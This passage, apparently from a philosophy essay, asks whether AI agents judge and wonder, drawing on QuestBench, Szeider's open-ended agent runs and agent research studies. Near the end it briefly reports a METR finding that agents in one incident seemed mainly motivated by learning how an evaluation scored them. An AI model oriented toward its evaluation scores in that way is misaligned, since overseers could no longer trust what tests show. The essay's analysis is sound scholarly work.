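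Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue more generally, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that the growing resemblance between what people and models write hides a deep difference between how people form judgements and how models generate text. They may well be right about the difference, but very different processes can lead to the same judgement. A chess master may see the best move at a glance, while a beginner finds it by working through the possibilities one by one. Anyone who thinks that models don't judge has to say which part of the human process is essential to judging and show that models lack it.

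*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) describes their warning about epistemia as sound but based on the wrong comparison. On its reading, epistemia occurs when a persuasive answer gives the impression that somebody has already done the work of judging, which makes it a danger for readers. A reader who believes an answer because it is well written hasn't checked it, and her mistake is the same whether the writer judged carefully or not at all. We can therefore accept the warning without accepting that models only simulate judgement.

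These ratings best fit the account of judging as activating a belief. A model that recognises a newspaper's address and calls the paper unreliable seems to be drawing on something it has stored. It is less clear whether the model accepted its own rating, because the researchers required it to choose one of two labels, and a model can choose a label without taking it to be true. Stronger evidence would come from an agent that rated a site as unreliable and later, during another task, looked for a second source before using a story from that site.

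### Asking for the missing number

An agent that settles a question too early may never notice that it lacked information it needed. Li and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps. In one of their examples, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now. The answer is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ is the number she ate. The problem already gives *x*₁ = 1, so the useful question is about *x*₀.

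Every problem in QuestBench lacks just one piece of information in this way, and the model has to choose, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The problems cover school mathematics, logic about the traits of an imaginary woman called Alice, and planning how to stack blocks when part of the starting arrangement is unknown. Li and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, including GPT-4o, an early version of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models got over 80 per cent of the mathematics problems right but only 40 to 50 per cent of the logic and planning problems.

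The lower scores are still far better than chance. Someone picking questions at random from the lists would need about six tries on average to find a right one in the logic problems, and more than 18 in the planning problems. But models often chose the wrong question for a problem they could solve when nothing was missing, so solving a problem and seeing what one would need in order to solve it are evidently different abilities. For example, an agent that can repair a server once it knows the time zone might not think to ask what the time zone is.

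Choosing correctly is evidence that a model understands the problem well enough to recognise what would settle it. There is also slight evidence of the guidance that Drucker requires for wondering. The models did worse on logic problems that required working further back from the goal to find the missing fact, which suggests that they were working backwards. This pattern was weaker in the planning problems.

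But a simple program can find the missing variable by checking every one in turn, and would score full marks without wondering about Alice. The format is another reason for caution, because Teague thinks people who wonder come up with possible answers themselves, whereas Li and colleagues gave the models a list to choose from. The instructions also asked for a question, so a model could choose one without being in the questioning state that Carruthers describes. It would be more convincing if an agent stopped in the middle of an ordinary job to ask for a fact nobody had told it to look for.

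### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider ran six models as agents, three times each, and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. An agent could save notes and send messages to an operator, who answered briefly. Each time an agent finished a response, the program ran it again with everything it had written so far, for ten cycles.

The agents were never idle. They gave themselves projects in seven runs, devised experiments on their own behaviour in four, and wrote philosophy about what they were in seven. What they did depended heavily on the model. They gave themselves projects in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and wrote philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1.

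One o3 agent explored the behaviour of ants. Ants find short routes by following scent trails that other ants have left, and programmers have copied the method. While reviewing how such programs fail, the agent proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It wrote out the procedure, worked through the mathematics for a case with two routes, and drafted a simulation. It could not run the code, so it traced through it step by step and found four mistakes.

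This is a better candidate for wondering than anything in QuestBench. The agent raised its own questions, came up with answers and tested them against what it had already written, all of which Drucker and Teague look for. Nobody had asked about ants, and nothing in the run rewarded the agent for what it found.

However, the prompt could explain this behaviour. It offered the agent freedom, but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The o3 agent's stated aim was to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration". An agent that explores because its instructions tell it to has a task, though a vague one. Training had also rewarded o3 for finishing pieces of work, and Szeider thinks that training on human writing explains the behaviour better than real self-awareness does.

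The consistency between runs is also less impressive than it sounds. Szeider set the temperature close to zero for every model, which left little to chance, and started every run of a model from the same prompt, so similar runs are to be expected. But these settings can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at zero and still produced all three kinds of behaviour.

On Deigan's account, we should look for signs of a craving to know. An inventor who longed to know whether her idea worked would ask someone to test it. No agent in any of the runs asked for extra capabilities, so the o3 agent apparently never asked for a way to run the simulation it had written. Perhaps it had a mild craving and put up with the restriction, but its behaviour is easier to explain if it was producing the documents that a research project normally contains.

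An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro asked whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by sending the operator a message about complex systems. Instead, it began by reading its saved description of itself. It wrote that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to do so and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery. It then decided to predict only the general type of its next action.

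The agent recorded that its prediction had failed and changed its method as a result, which gives some reason to think it responds to evidence. But the prediction did not affect what the agent did, although the agent could have made it come true simply by sending the message. A person may also fail to do what she predicted, but if she had really wanted to know whether she could foresee her own actions, she would probably not have settled for an easier prediction. The "pull" may be no more than the routine of an agent that begins by reading its notes.

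We can't rely on the excited language to decide the matter. At the end of the runs, Szeider had each model rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (an inner life as rich as a human's). He also gave models the records of other models' runs, presented as their own. Grok rated itself 1 after its own runs, but averaged 9.3 when given Claude Sonnet 4's records. An agent's account of how fascinated it was may likewise depend mostly on the text it has just read.

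### Where a question comes from

The questions about the late report had different origins. The employee asked why it was late. To answer that, the agent had reason to ask whether the time zone had changed. If the agent had fixed the clock and then asked why servers keep time as they do, though the answer was of no use to anyone, it would have been pursuing a question for its own sake.

Drucker can count pursuing any of these questions as wondering, whatever the reason for taking it up, but Deigan can do so only if the question arouses a craving. For Deigan, the best evidence would be an agent pursuing a question for its own sake, since no instruction or reward would explain the pursuit. In Szeider's runs, however, the prompt still supplied an instruction of sorts.

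Agents mostly work on questions that people have set. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. A rejected result can still express a judgement. The studies are stronger evidence that agents can carry out a long investigation than that they can tell when they have answered the question. A program that can investigate but can't tell when it has found the answer may be searching without wondering about the question.

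METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents in one incident seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how an evaluation scored them. Students often want to know how an examiner will mark their work, and many lose interest after the exam. To find a question that an agent pursues for its own sake, we would have to look at what it does when the answer can no longer affect its score or help with its job. For example, an agent that had repaired the clock might go on reading old logs to find out when the fault began. But its training might have taught it to be thorough, so we would also need to check whether it stopped once it had found the date or read to the end of the logs.
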